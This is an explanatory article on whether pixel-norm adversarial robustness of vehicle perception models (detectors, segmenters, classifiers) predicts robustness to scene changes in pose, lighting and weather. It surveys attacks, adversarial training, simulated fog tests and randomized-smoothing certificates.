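# Does robustness to small pixel perturbations predict robustness to scene changes in vehicle perception?

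## Driving perception models, their scores and small-pixel attacks

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems depend on software that turns camera images into a description of the road, including where other vehicles are, which sign stands ahead and which surface is drivable. Engineers build most of this software from neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled images. Researchers have known for more than a decade how to make such networks give wrong answers by changing an image's pixel values by amounts a person hardly notices. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and the processing of lidar (laser ranging) data among the driving tasks open to such attacks.

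Researchers usually call a network "robust" if it keeps its accuracy under these alterations. A more exact name is *pixel-norm robustness*, because a norm, a measure of size, limits how far the pixel values may change. Vehicles also encounter *semantic scene changes*, such as rain, dusk or a van lying on its side across two lanes, which alter the scene but not what the objects in it are. Withstanding pixel perturbations of size ε doesn't guarantee that a detector will withstand scene changes. Much of the difficulty in inferring one from the other is that the first claim is itself unclear, since "withstanding" can mean several things, ε is tied to one way of measuring, and a detector's score is harder to interpret than a percentage of right answers.

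### What the models output, and how researchers score them

An image classifier takes a whole image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest number, such as "speed limit 50" for a crop of a traffic sign. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered images.

An object detector must locate objects as well as classify them. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, write its output as a list of K detections, each a pair (pₖ, bₖ), where K varies from image to image. Here pₖ holds a probability for every class, including "background", and bₖ = [x, y, w, h] gives the position, width and height of a box. Many detectors first propose several overlapping boxes for one object, then use non-maximum suppression to keep the most confident box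 and delete its near-duplicates. A segmenter gives every pixel a class, such as road, pavement or pedestrian, instead of drawing boxes.

The standard measure of how closely a predicted box matches the true box is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as a hit if the threshold is 0.5 and a miss if it is 0.75.

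Average precision then summarises all the detections for one class. The scorer sorts them by confidence and computes, at each point in the list, the precision (the share of boxes up to that point that are hits) and the recall (the share of true objects found by that point). Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall. For example, if there are two real cars and the detections, in order of confidence, are a hit, a false alarm and a hit, precision is 1 when the first car is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so average precision is about 0.83. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. Confident false alarms and missed objects both lower it.

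On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, the main version of mAP also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted car box above would count as a hit at four of them. Zhang and Wang use only the 0.5 threshold, which gives the same detector a higher score, so their scores are not directly comparable with recent COCO scores.

The usual score for segmentation models is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotator gave that class, divided by the number that at least one of them gave it. mIoU is the average of these values over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If 90 of 100 pixels are road and 10 are pedestrian, a model that labels everything road gets 90% of the pixels right. Its IoU is 0.9 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so its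 mIoU is 0.45.

### How large is a small change?

An image can be written as a list of pixel values x, and an alteration as a list δ of the amounts to add. Yan and Yin give the general definition of the size of δ, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Two cases matter here. The ℓ2 norm (p = 2) is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|. The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest norm the attacker may use.

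A grey picture of four pixels can show how the two differ. Suppose its values are 100, 150, 200 and 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Alteration δ | New pixel values | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 108, 142, 208, 42 | 8 | 16 |
| 0, 0, +12, 0 | 100, 150, 212, 50 | 12 | 12 |
| every value halved | 50, 75, 100, 25 | 100 | about 137 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8 permits the first alteration but not the second, while an ℓ2 budget of 12 permits the second but not the first, so "robust at ε" is meaningless without the norm. The darkening in the last row, a crude stand-in for dusk, is more than twelve times the ℓ∞ budget, although a person would easily recognise a street darkened this way.

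Papers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets appear as fractions such as 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. Its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters the true label. The ℓ2 norm depends heavily on image size. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, while the same change to a 300 × 300 colour image gives about 16. A change of 8/255 can be visible, and Zhang and Wang describe the result as noticeable, though not severe.

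### Projected gradient descent, step by step

A budget allows too many altered images to try them all, so attackers search. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Yan and Yin call the de facto effective gradient-based attack. The attack is "white-box", meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its weights, and it proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a loss L(f(x), y), a number that grows as the model's output f(x) moves away from the correct answer y. In training, engineers lower this number by changing the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises it by changing the image.
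2. Start from a random point inside the budget, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and +ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which tells the attacker whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. Keep only the sign, and move each pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back into the budget: reset any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep all pixels within the valid range.
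5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) ]

The same four-pixel picture can illustrate one round with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the random start is +5, −2, 0, +7 and the gradient signs are +, −, −, +, the step changes the alteration to +7, −4, −2, +9. The last entry exceeds the budget of 8, so the projection cuts it to +8, and the picture becomes 107, 146, 198, 58. The next round starts from there.

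The sign step ignores the size of the gradient because of the ℓ∞ budget. For a small alteration, the loss changes by roughly Σgᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and δᵢ is the change to that pixel. If each δᵢ can be anything up to ε in either direction, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient, and the gain is ε·Σ|gᵢ|. That total grows with the number of pixels. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives the usual explanation of why such attacks work: deep networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny, aligned changes add up to a large change in output. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of full size. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, because the linear approximation holds only for small changes.

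*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmenters and 61 detectors, uses typical, modest settings of ε = 8/255, steps of 0.01 and 20 rounds. The attack procedure does not consider weather, light or the position of objects. It constructs a single image, close to the original, that ordinary driving would be very unlikely to produce.

### When the target is a detector

A classifier has one obvious loss to attack, but a detector has at least two, a classification loss for the labels and a localisation loss for the boxes. Both depend on a shared network, and Zhang and Wang found that attacking either loss damages both classification and localisation. Their standard detector scored 72.1 mAP on the clean images of PASCAL VOC, a data set with 20 object classes. With a perturbation budget of ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale), it scored 1.5 when they attacked the classification loss and 0.0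 when they attacked the localisation loss. Even at ε = 2, its score fell to about 4.

They also sorted the errors into boxes that stayed roughly in place but carried the wrong label, objects that vanished, and detections where there was nothing. All three lower mAP, so the score cannot distinguish a missed pedestrian from a phantom one, although a car would react to them in opposite ways. In one example image in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, the detector reported many nonexistent objects under PGD but missed most of the real ones under synthetic fog and blur. A single image proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that equal falls in mAP under pixel attacks and scene changes come from the same weakness.

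Recent detectors are hardly more robust. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacks detection transformers, the family that now leads the major detection benchmarks. In these models, an encoder lets each region of the image draw on information from other regions, in proportions called attention weights. The attack runs the model on the clean image, selects the regions inside the predicted boxes, and sets a corrupted target for the weights there, such as the same weight everywhere. Ten rounds of PGD at 8/255 then push the weights towards that target, without using the detection losses. On COCO, the attack reduced DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP and the stronger DINO-Swin-L from 56.8 to 1.44. The best earlier attack had left DINO-Swin-L at 7.3. Four quite different corrupted targets gave similar drops.

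A detector's score under attack therefore depends on what the attack targets. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* used only generic attacks so that it could treat all architectures alike. In its tests, DINO with a large Swin backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) was among a small group with comparatively good scores under attack. With the same perturbation limit of 8/255, Jayasundara and colleagues reduced the score of a detector of that type almost to zero. The benchmark lists among its limitations that generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

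Scores can vary widely even among off-the-shelf attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tests detectors built on eight frozen pretrained backbones. Seven attacks cut their COCO mAP by 50 to 67% on average. The mAP of the detector with the conventionally supervised backbone fell from 37.0 to 19.6 under PGD but to 9.1 under another attack, so testing with PGD alone would make it look about twice as robust as the other attack shows.

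Segmenters show the same pattern. The attack loss is a sum over pixels, and pushing a pixel further once it is wrong gains nothing, so SegPGD and CosPGD, two attacks made for segmentation, reweight the pixels. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that ten iterations of a plain iterative attack reduce the mIoU of PSPNet, an undefended segmenter, from 76.9 to 4.1. The same number of iterations reduces it to 1.9 with SegPGD and 0.1 with CosPGD. Across the benchmark, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 made almost all segmenters fail completely, including those trained on the German street scenes of Cityscapes.

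Most of the detector figures come from COCO, which is not a driving data set, and all of them assume an attacker with some access to a model. Even so, they show that standard detectors do not withstand perturbations of ε = 8/255, so these detectors lack the pixel robustness from which one might infer robustness to rain. That inference is only worth testing on models hardened against such perturbations.

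### Adversarial training and what it costs

The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training: attack the model during training and teach it the right answer on the attacked images. As a formula, for a model f with weights θ,

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each training image x with label y that raises the current model's loss the most. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images, with the loss averaged (E) over the training data. Because the weights change after every batch, the attack must be rerun each time. The norm and budget in the training rule define the permitted changes, and the model learns to handle those changes.

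Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness conflict in principle for some data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that predict the right class but that tiny pixel changes can flip. Adversarially trained models can't rely on these features, so they lose the accuracy that standard models gain from them. Even the leading CIFAR-10 classifier in the *RobustBench* paper, which dates from March 2021 and used extra training data, got 92.2% of clean images and 66.6% of attacked images right.

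Developers can choose how much to pay. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for every difference between the model's output on the clean image and on its attacked copy. *SORA* (2026) writes the objective as

L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger β gives more robustness and less clean accuracy; the recommended value for CIFAR-10 is 6.

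Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images in visual place recognition, a task closer to driving. The system works out where a street photo was taken by finding its best match in a database of known places. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) starts from two pretrained models with no robustness. Three passes through the training data with plain adversarial training lowered their clean top-match accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points. The paper's own, gentler method reached robust scores of 47.3 and 55.3 while losing less than 5 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training eventually exceeded those scores, but by then it had lowered clean accuracy by 14.3 and 13.0 points. It is doubtful that a carmaker would accept such a loss on the ordinary images that make up nearly all driving.

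Adversarial training of a detector also requires choosing which loss to attack. Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of the classification and localisation losses point in partly different directions, so they can interfere with each other in an attack on the summed loss. They therefore made two altered copies of every training image, one with a sign step on each loss, and trained on the copy with the higher total loss. The table gives their results in mAP on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8. DAG and RAP are earlier attacks by other researchers, which Zhang and Wang did not use in training.

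| Loss attacked during training | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on localisation | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard model) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| localisation only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| both, as one sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| the worse of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

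Every hardened version beats the standard model under attack by a wide margin, but loses at least 20 points on clean images. Even the best of them gets less than half the standard model's clean score when Zhang and Wang attack either loss. Segmenters can lose much less on clean images. One adversarially trained PSPNet in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* scored 76.0 mIoU on clean images, against 76.9 for the standard model, and 23.0 under CosPGD, against 0.1. It is still far from safe, since the attack takes its score from 76.0 to 23.0.

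The protection also tends to be limited to attacks similar to the one used in training. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack objective, one budget and one detection loss, which may limit how well it carries over to attacks or architectures outside the training setup. The experiments in *PBCAT* (2025) support this for adversarial patches, small areas of the image that the attacker may change much more strongly. Against one such patch attack, on a data set of images of people, a detector trained with patches in mind reached an average precision of 58.0% at the 0.5 threshold, 28.1% ahead of the same detector after ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training. Patches are still pixel attacks, and fog or a low sun differs much more from the attacks used in training.

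### Three claims behind the word "robust"

In papers and product documents "robust" can stand for any of three claims, and they support different conclusions.

A study may report a *score under attack*. For classifiers, Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still gets right. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Mask2Former, a segmenter, looked slightly more robust than its rivals under the 20-round PGD attack in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*. When the benchmark's team ran the attack for 40 rounds, at a budget of only 2/255, Mask2Former fell to 0.35% mIoU while a small SegFormer model kept 3.8%. Mask2Former had done better in the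 shorter test only because it was harder to attack. Since a single attack can overstate robustness, *RobustBench* scores classifiers with four different attacks in sequence and invites outsiders to try others.

It may also describe the *training*, meaning that the developers used adversarial training, regardless of how well it worked. All four hardened detectors in the table above fit this description, and their scores under DAG range from 17.2 to 28.5.

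A claim of robustness may also refer to a *proof*. For some models one can compute a certified radius, a norm distance around a given image within which no perturbation can change the model's answer. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a very conservative one, and *LipSSD* describes them as still at an early stage for object detection. A claim that a vehicle detector withstands ε therefore most likely relies on a score under attack, and should be reported with the attack, the loss, the norm and the number of rounds.

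## Changes in pose, lighting, weather and texture as a test

Dusk, fog and an overturned van change the scene before the camera records it, whereas a norm measures changes made to the image afterwards. To test a detector against such scene changes, researchers need a way to describe scenes, a rule for which scenes to include, and a way to turn each one into an image.

### From scene parameters to an image

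A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a three-dimensional scene. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write it as a function:

x = R(φ), with φ = {V, T, B, C, L}

Here x is the image, V contains the corner points of the small triangles that form an object's surface, T is the texture on that surface, B is the background, C describes the camera and L describes the light. Road scenes need more entries in φ, such as fog density. The entries of φ are the *scene parameters*. A semantic scene change is a change from one φ to another that leaves the correct answer the same in kind.

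The tester sets a range for each parameter, which gives a set Φ of allowed scenes. For a model f, the failure set is

F = { φ in Φ : f fails on R(φ) }

A failure region is a region of parameter space where the detector fails, for example every scene with the sun within 10° of the horizon and visibility below 100 m. Its size depends on what counts as a failure. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) counts a detector as fooled when its confidence in the true class is 0.3 or lower.

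An attacker can search Φ much as PGD searches pixel values. Jain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*, give the recipe. They compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel, as before, and multiply it by the rate at which each pixel changes with each scene parameter:

∇φ L = (∂R/∂φ)ᵀ ∇ₓ L

An attacker can use the gradient to work out whether turning the car slightly to the left would raise the loss. Most standard renderers don't supply the derivatives ∂R/∂φ, so Alcorn and colleagues estimated the gradient by changing one parameter slightly at a time and rendering again. In their tests, this search reached a chosen wrong class for 92% of targets, compared with 78% for random search. Random search does so well because an object's pose has only six parameters, whereas a 1280 × 960 colour image has about 3.7 million values.

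Scene parameters have no common unit, so a single ε can't limit both a rotation in degrees and a percentage increase in fog. Jain and colleagues gave each parameter its own step size and chose the sizes by having three people inspect the results. When they moved the points on a car's surface too far, the car became too distorted to look like a vehicle.

### What moves, and whether the label moves with it

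Pose consists of three numbers for position and three for rotation: yaw (turning on the spot), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tipping sideways). Changing the pose alters an object's bounding box but usually not its class, so every test image needs a new true box. A renderer can calculate the box by projecting the object's corners into the image. Jain and colleagues avoided this step by keeping the pose changes so small that the original boxes still fitted. Signs need more care because a change of pose can alter their meaning. For example, rolling a left-pointing arrow by half a turn makes it point right.

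The lighting parameters are the sun's altitude (its height above the horizon), its azimuth (its compass direction) and the strength of the light. Changing them doesn't change an object's class or bounding box. One brightness setting can't replace these parameters, because a low sun lights up the road when it is behind the car but causes glare in the camera when it is ahead.

Weather parameters include cloud, rain and fog. Fog has a simple standard model, which Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, apply to each pixel:

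I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Simulated fog changes a pixel's value from J to Jt + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd), A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the fog's density. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is ln(20)/β. The densest simulated fog has β = 0.06 per metre and a visibility of 50 m. If a dark car has pixel value 40 and the fog has brightness 200, then at 25 m t is 0.22 and the car's pixels rise to about 164, a change more than fifteen times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8. The car is still recognisable, and its class and bounding box haven't changed.

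At 100 m in the same fog, t is 0.0025, so the car differs from the fog by 0.4 of a grey level, which an ordinary 8-bit image can't record. People miss this car too, but *FogDrive* still labels it because the data set labels vehicles out to 100 m and uses the same labels at every fog density. A detector tested on *FogDrive* can therefore lose points for missing cars that left no trace in the image.

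*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) is a set of road photographs taken in bad conditions and labelled in two rounds. Annotators first label each photograph alone and leave blank whatever they can't identify. They then fill in the gaps using a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the surrounding video. A mask records the pixels whose label changed between the two rounds. Besides ordinary mIoU, the data set has a score that rewards a model for low confidence inside the mask and high confidence outside it. A tester can therefore distinguish a car that the model should have found from one that the annotators couldn't identify from that photograph alone. Whether human sight should set the limit for a vehicle depends on the driving requirement.

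Changing texture is more likely to change the correct answer than changing pose, lighting or weather. A car painted in a strange pattern is still a car, and a detector that reports a cyclist when a van has a life-size photograph of one on its rear doors is wrong. But if someone repaints a "50" sign as "80", the correct answer becomes "80", so the test should either exclude that scene or relabel it.

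In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele replaced one object in each COCO photograph with a synthetic version in the same pose, then searched for the appearance that most confused YOLOv3, a fast detector. To keep the label true, they allowed only blends of the appearances of real objects from the same class. The detector's score fell from 81.2 to 62.4 mAP (at the 0.5 threshold). Human judges accepted the original label for 93% of the edited objects, against 99% of the real ones, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of the fall. When the search could also move the object, the score fell to 59.5, close to the 58.7 under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 confined to a single object's box.

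### Failure rate and worst case

A failure set can be summarised in two ways. The *semantic failure rate* is the probability that a scene falls into it, when scenes come from a stated distribution D:

failure rate = P(φ in F), with φ drawn from D

*Worst-case semantic robustness* is the model's performance at the most damaging φ that a search finds within the stated ranges. The two measures can rank detectors in opposite order, as an invented example shows. Each cell of the grid gives the percentage of scenes in which detector A misses the car ahead, followed by the same figure for detector B. The number in brackets is the percentage of all driving that falls in that cell.

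| Sun | No fog | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 / 5 (50) | 2 / 6 (8) | 10 / 10 (2) |
| Low | 2 / 6 (16) | 5 / 8 (3) | 30 / 15 (1) |
| Below the horizon | 2 / 7 (14) | 10 / 10 (4) | 90 / 20 (2) |

When each condition is weighted by its share of driving, A misses the car in 4.1% of scenes and B in 6.3%, so A has the lower failure rate. B is far better in the worst condition, dense fog at night, where it misses the car in 20% of scenes and A misses it in 90%.

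Both summaries depend on the tester's choices. If the tester draws all nine cells equally often, as a simple random test would, the failure rates become 16.9% for A and 9.7% for B, and the ranking flips. If the stated ranges end at light fog, the worst cells tie at 10%. The worst-case result can also overstate robustness, as a score under PGD can, because a finer grid might contain a worse scene.

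### Filters, renderings and recordings

Testers get their images from three sources, which control different things.

*Common corruptions* are filters applied to finished images, such as noise, blur, synthetic fog or a change of brightness, usually at graded severities. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses four such filters. Its fog filter blends each image with a smoothed pattern of random haze, at an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8. Its glare filter adds a bright blob at a random place, which may be on the road surface. Everything else stays fixed, including objects, traffic, camera and labels, so any fall in the score comes from the filter. But the fog filter ignores distance, so a car 10 m away gets as much haze on average as one 100 m away, whereas real fog would leave the closer car nearly clear. Filters of this kind also cannot turn a car, move its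 shadow or make the road reflect headlights.

Some filters use the distance to each pixel. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) applies the fog formula above with an estimate of scene depth, and *RobustSpring* (2025) renders snow, rain and fog in the three-dimensional scene. *Lost in Fog* (2026) uses a fog coefficient of 0.3 for a visibility of about 500 m and 0.7 for about 100 m. These figures can only be rough, since the formula requires five times the coefficient for a fifth of the visibility, and 0.7 is only about 2.3 times 0.3. The evidence from detectors and segmenters addresses whether synthetic filters predict behaviour in real weather.

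A tester can change one parameter of a rendered or simulated scene and hold the rest constant. *FogDrive* contains 666 scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, each rendered with identical geometry in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Its camera fog is a depth-based filter added to the simulator's images. The filter uses a single fog brightness, so it can't reproduce the uneven glow of headlights in the night scenes, which make up half the set. In the same paper, Panwar and colleagues compared programs that remove fog from an image before detection, and found that two standard measures of image similarity, PSNR and SSIM, poorly predicted how much each program helped the detector. PSNR depends only on the squared pixel differences between two images, so it is closely related to the ℓ2 norm.

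Simulation can't show whether a failure would also occur in a real photograph. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) lists the main limitations of the CARLA simulator: its images are not photorealistic, its weather effects are simplified, and its images stay sharp at speeds that would blur a real photograph.

Recorded images show real fog through real cameras, but very little stays fixed between them. *ACDC* contains 4,006 labelled images from Switzerland, about a thousand each in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For each image, the team drove the same route again in clear daylight and matched the frames by GPS. The place is the same, but the traffic and the exact viewpoint differ. The camera was also behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear weather. The team recorded only one condition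 at a time, with all the fog in daytime, so the data set has no dense fog at night, the combination in which detector A failed in the invented grid.

### Early experiments with pose and simulated scenes

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, on 30 detailed 3D models of things found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles. To check the quality of the renderings, they first showed the classifier 36 ordinary upright views of each object. It was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% on real ImageNet photographs. They then drew poses at random, with every rotation equally likely and the object anywhere in the camera's view up to a set distance. For the median object, the classifier was right in 3.09% of these poses, and its accuracy differed by at most 2.29 points between bright, medium and dark lighting.

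One test started from poses that the classifier got right and varied one parameter at a time to find the smallest change that caused an error. The median was 8.0° for pitch, 9.2° for roll and 10.3° for yaw. A sideways shift of two pixels could also cause an error.

The 3.09% figure comes from a distribution of poses that no road produces, in which a bus is as likely to be upside down as upright. The same classifier classified 83.2% of images of the same objects correctly under a different distribution of poses, and its correct answers in the random test came mostly from objects close to the camera. The small rotations are more worrying for driving, because vehicles turn and tilt by 10° on ordinary roads. However, these thresholds are the smallest changes found to cause an error from each starting pose, and many 10° turns would not cause one.

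The detector YOLOv3 also got wrong 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, counting only the 13 objects whose classes YOLOv3 was trained to detect. Retraining helped little on new objects. After Alcorn and colleagues trained another classifier, AlexNet, on strange poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on such poses fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it still got 89.2% wrong on seven other objects from the same classes.

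Hamdi and colleagues tried to map the whole set of scenes that fool a detector. They placed one object at a time, from 100 shapes in 12 classes, in an urban scene in the 3D graphics program Blender. Eight parameters described the scene, including the distance and angles of the camera and the angles of the light. For each class they rendered 20,000 random scenes, kept the 100 on which YOLOv3 did worst, and trained a generator network to propose similar parameter settings. They then repeated the process with the generator's proposals added to the pool. Averaged over the classes, 45.7% of new random scenes fooled the detector, compared with 80.5% of scenes from the final generator. For bicycles the figures were 13.3% and 65.8%, so a class that looks fairly safe under random testing can still have a large region of failure that a search finds easily.

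These rates shouldn't be taken as failure rates in traffic. The random scenes in the original pool fooled the detector 37.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the fresh sample, so even the baseline is uncertain by several percentage points. The detector also failed most often on views from above the front or rear of the object, and a camera at windscreen height seldom looks down on a car. In a few physical checks, YOLOv3 failed in the same way on photographs of a toy car taken from the same angles.

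They also attacked a complete driving program in CARLA by varying the camera's height, its pitch and the weather. Random settings made the program fail in 8% of tests on straight roads and in 48% when it had to navigate between two points. Settings from the generator made it fail every time. Weather mattered least of the three, and the program was very sensitive to small changes in the camera's position.

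Scene changes can also be more harmful in combination. When Jain and colleagues changed one thing at a time in computer-generated road scenes (the car's colour, position, angle or shape, the weather or the roadside plants), the SqueezeDet detector kept an mAP between 98.2 and 99.7, against 99.4 before. Moving, turning and slightly deforming the cars all at once cut it to 65.9. In a larger test with 882 altered images, the mAP fell from 85.95 to 57.78, while recall fell only from 93.6% to 93.2%. The detector still found nearly as many cars, so most of the loss in mAP must have come from false alarms that it ranked above true detections.

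### A stop sign in simulated fog

In a 2026 test by Vassilev and colleagues, a car in the CARLA simulator approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. Five detectors trained on COCO (two YOLO versions and three detection transformers) look for the sign, and the team averages their confidence. The detectors pass if the average reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stays at or above that level.

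The first round varied cloud, rain, fog density, sun azimuth and sun altitude at three levels each. It combined these with four degrees of obstruction, from a fully visible sign to one that was hard to make out, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Fog density and sun altitude had the most influence. Confidence fell steadily as fog increased, at every degree of obstruction, and the predictions were least stable in thick fog at night. A second round of 1,056 scenarios used wider ranges and more obstructions, including a sign with altered colour and texture. The table shows some of the failures.

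| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Night, heavy cloud, some rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Dusk, full cloud and rain, thick fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Low sun, very thick fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

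Every failure the team describes in detail involves an obstruction or an altered sign, so these cases can't show how much harm weather does by itself. On a clear day, the ambulance alone made the detectors miss the sign at the stopping distance. The team doesn't report the share of scenarios that failed. It often treats disagreement among the detectors as a warning, but, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, all five can miss the sign together.

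The pass mark is too lenient for rain because the team used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. By the team's own formula, a human driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. Weather therefore changes the required recognition distance as well as the image, so a detector that recognises the sign at 30 m should pass on a dry road but fail on a wet one.

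The finding that fog matters most seems to conflict with the results of Hamdi and colleagues, who tested a driving program for which weather mattered least. But the two tests covered different models and ranges. Hamdi and colleagues chose among preset conditions such as "clear sunset" and "cloudy after rain", and suggest that training had made their program insensitive to weather. Vassilev and colleagues raised the fog to two-thirds of the simulator's maximum in the first round and to the maximum in the second. A ranking of dangerous parameters holds only for the ranges tested, and covering more values takes many more scenarios. With ten levels per parameter instead of three, the first round would have needed 400,000 scenarios.

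The team also drove a real car twice towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person. At 10 miles per hour, the average confidence was high from 28 m, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m, and recovered by 7 m. At 25 miles per hour, it was near zero at the stopping distance of 19 m. Both drives support the simulator results on obstruction, but neither tested fog or a low sun.

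## What a guarantee against small pixel changes covers

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same for every image within some distance of a given image, including images nobody has tested. Certificates therefore offer a better chance of inferring scene robustness from pixel robustness than scores under attack, which reflect only the changes that were tried. If a photograph of a street at dusk lies within the certified distance of a clear photograph of the same street, the model must give the same answer for both. Whether this argument works depends on how large the certified distance is and how far apart the images are before and after a scene change.

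### From votes on noisy copies to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the exact radius for randomized smoothing, at the time the only certification method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier g as follows.

1. Make many copies of the image x and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
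2. Run f on each copy and count the votes for each class.
3. Give the class with the most votes as the answer of g. The guarantee applies to g, not to f.
4. From the counts, estimate a lower bound pA on the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy, and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other class.
5. Compute the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Since 99% of the curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. This means g gives the same answer for x and for every image within an ℓ2 distance of 1.16 from x.

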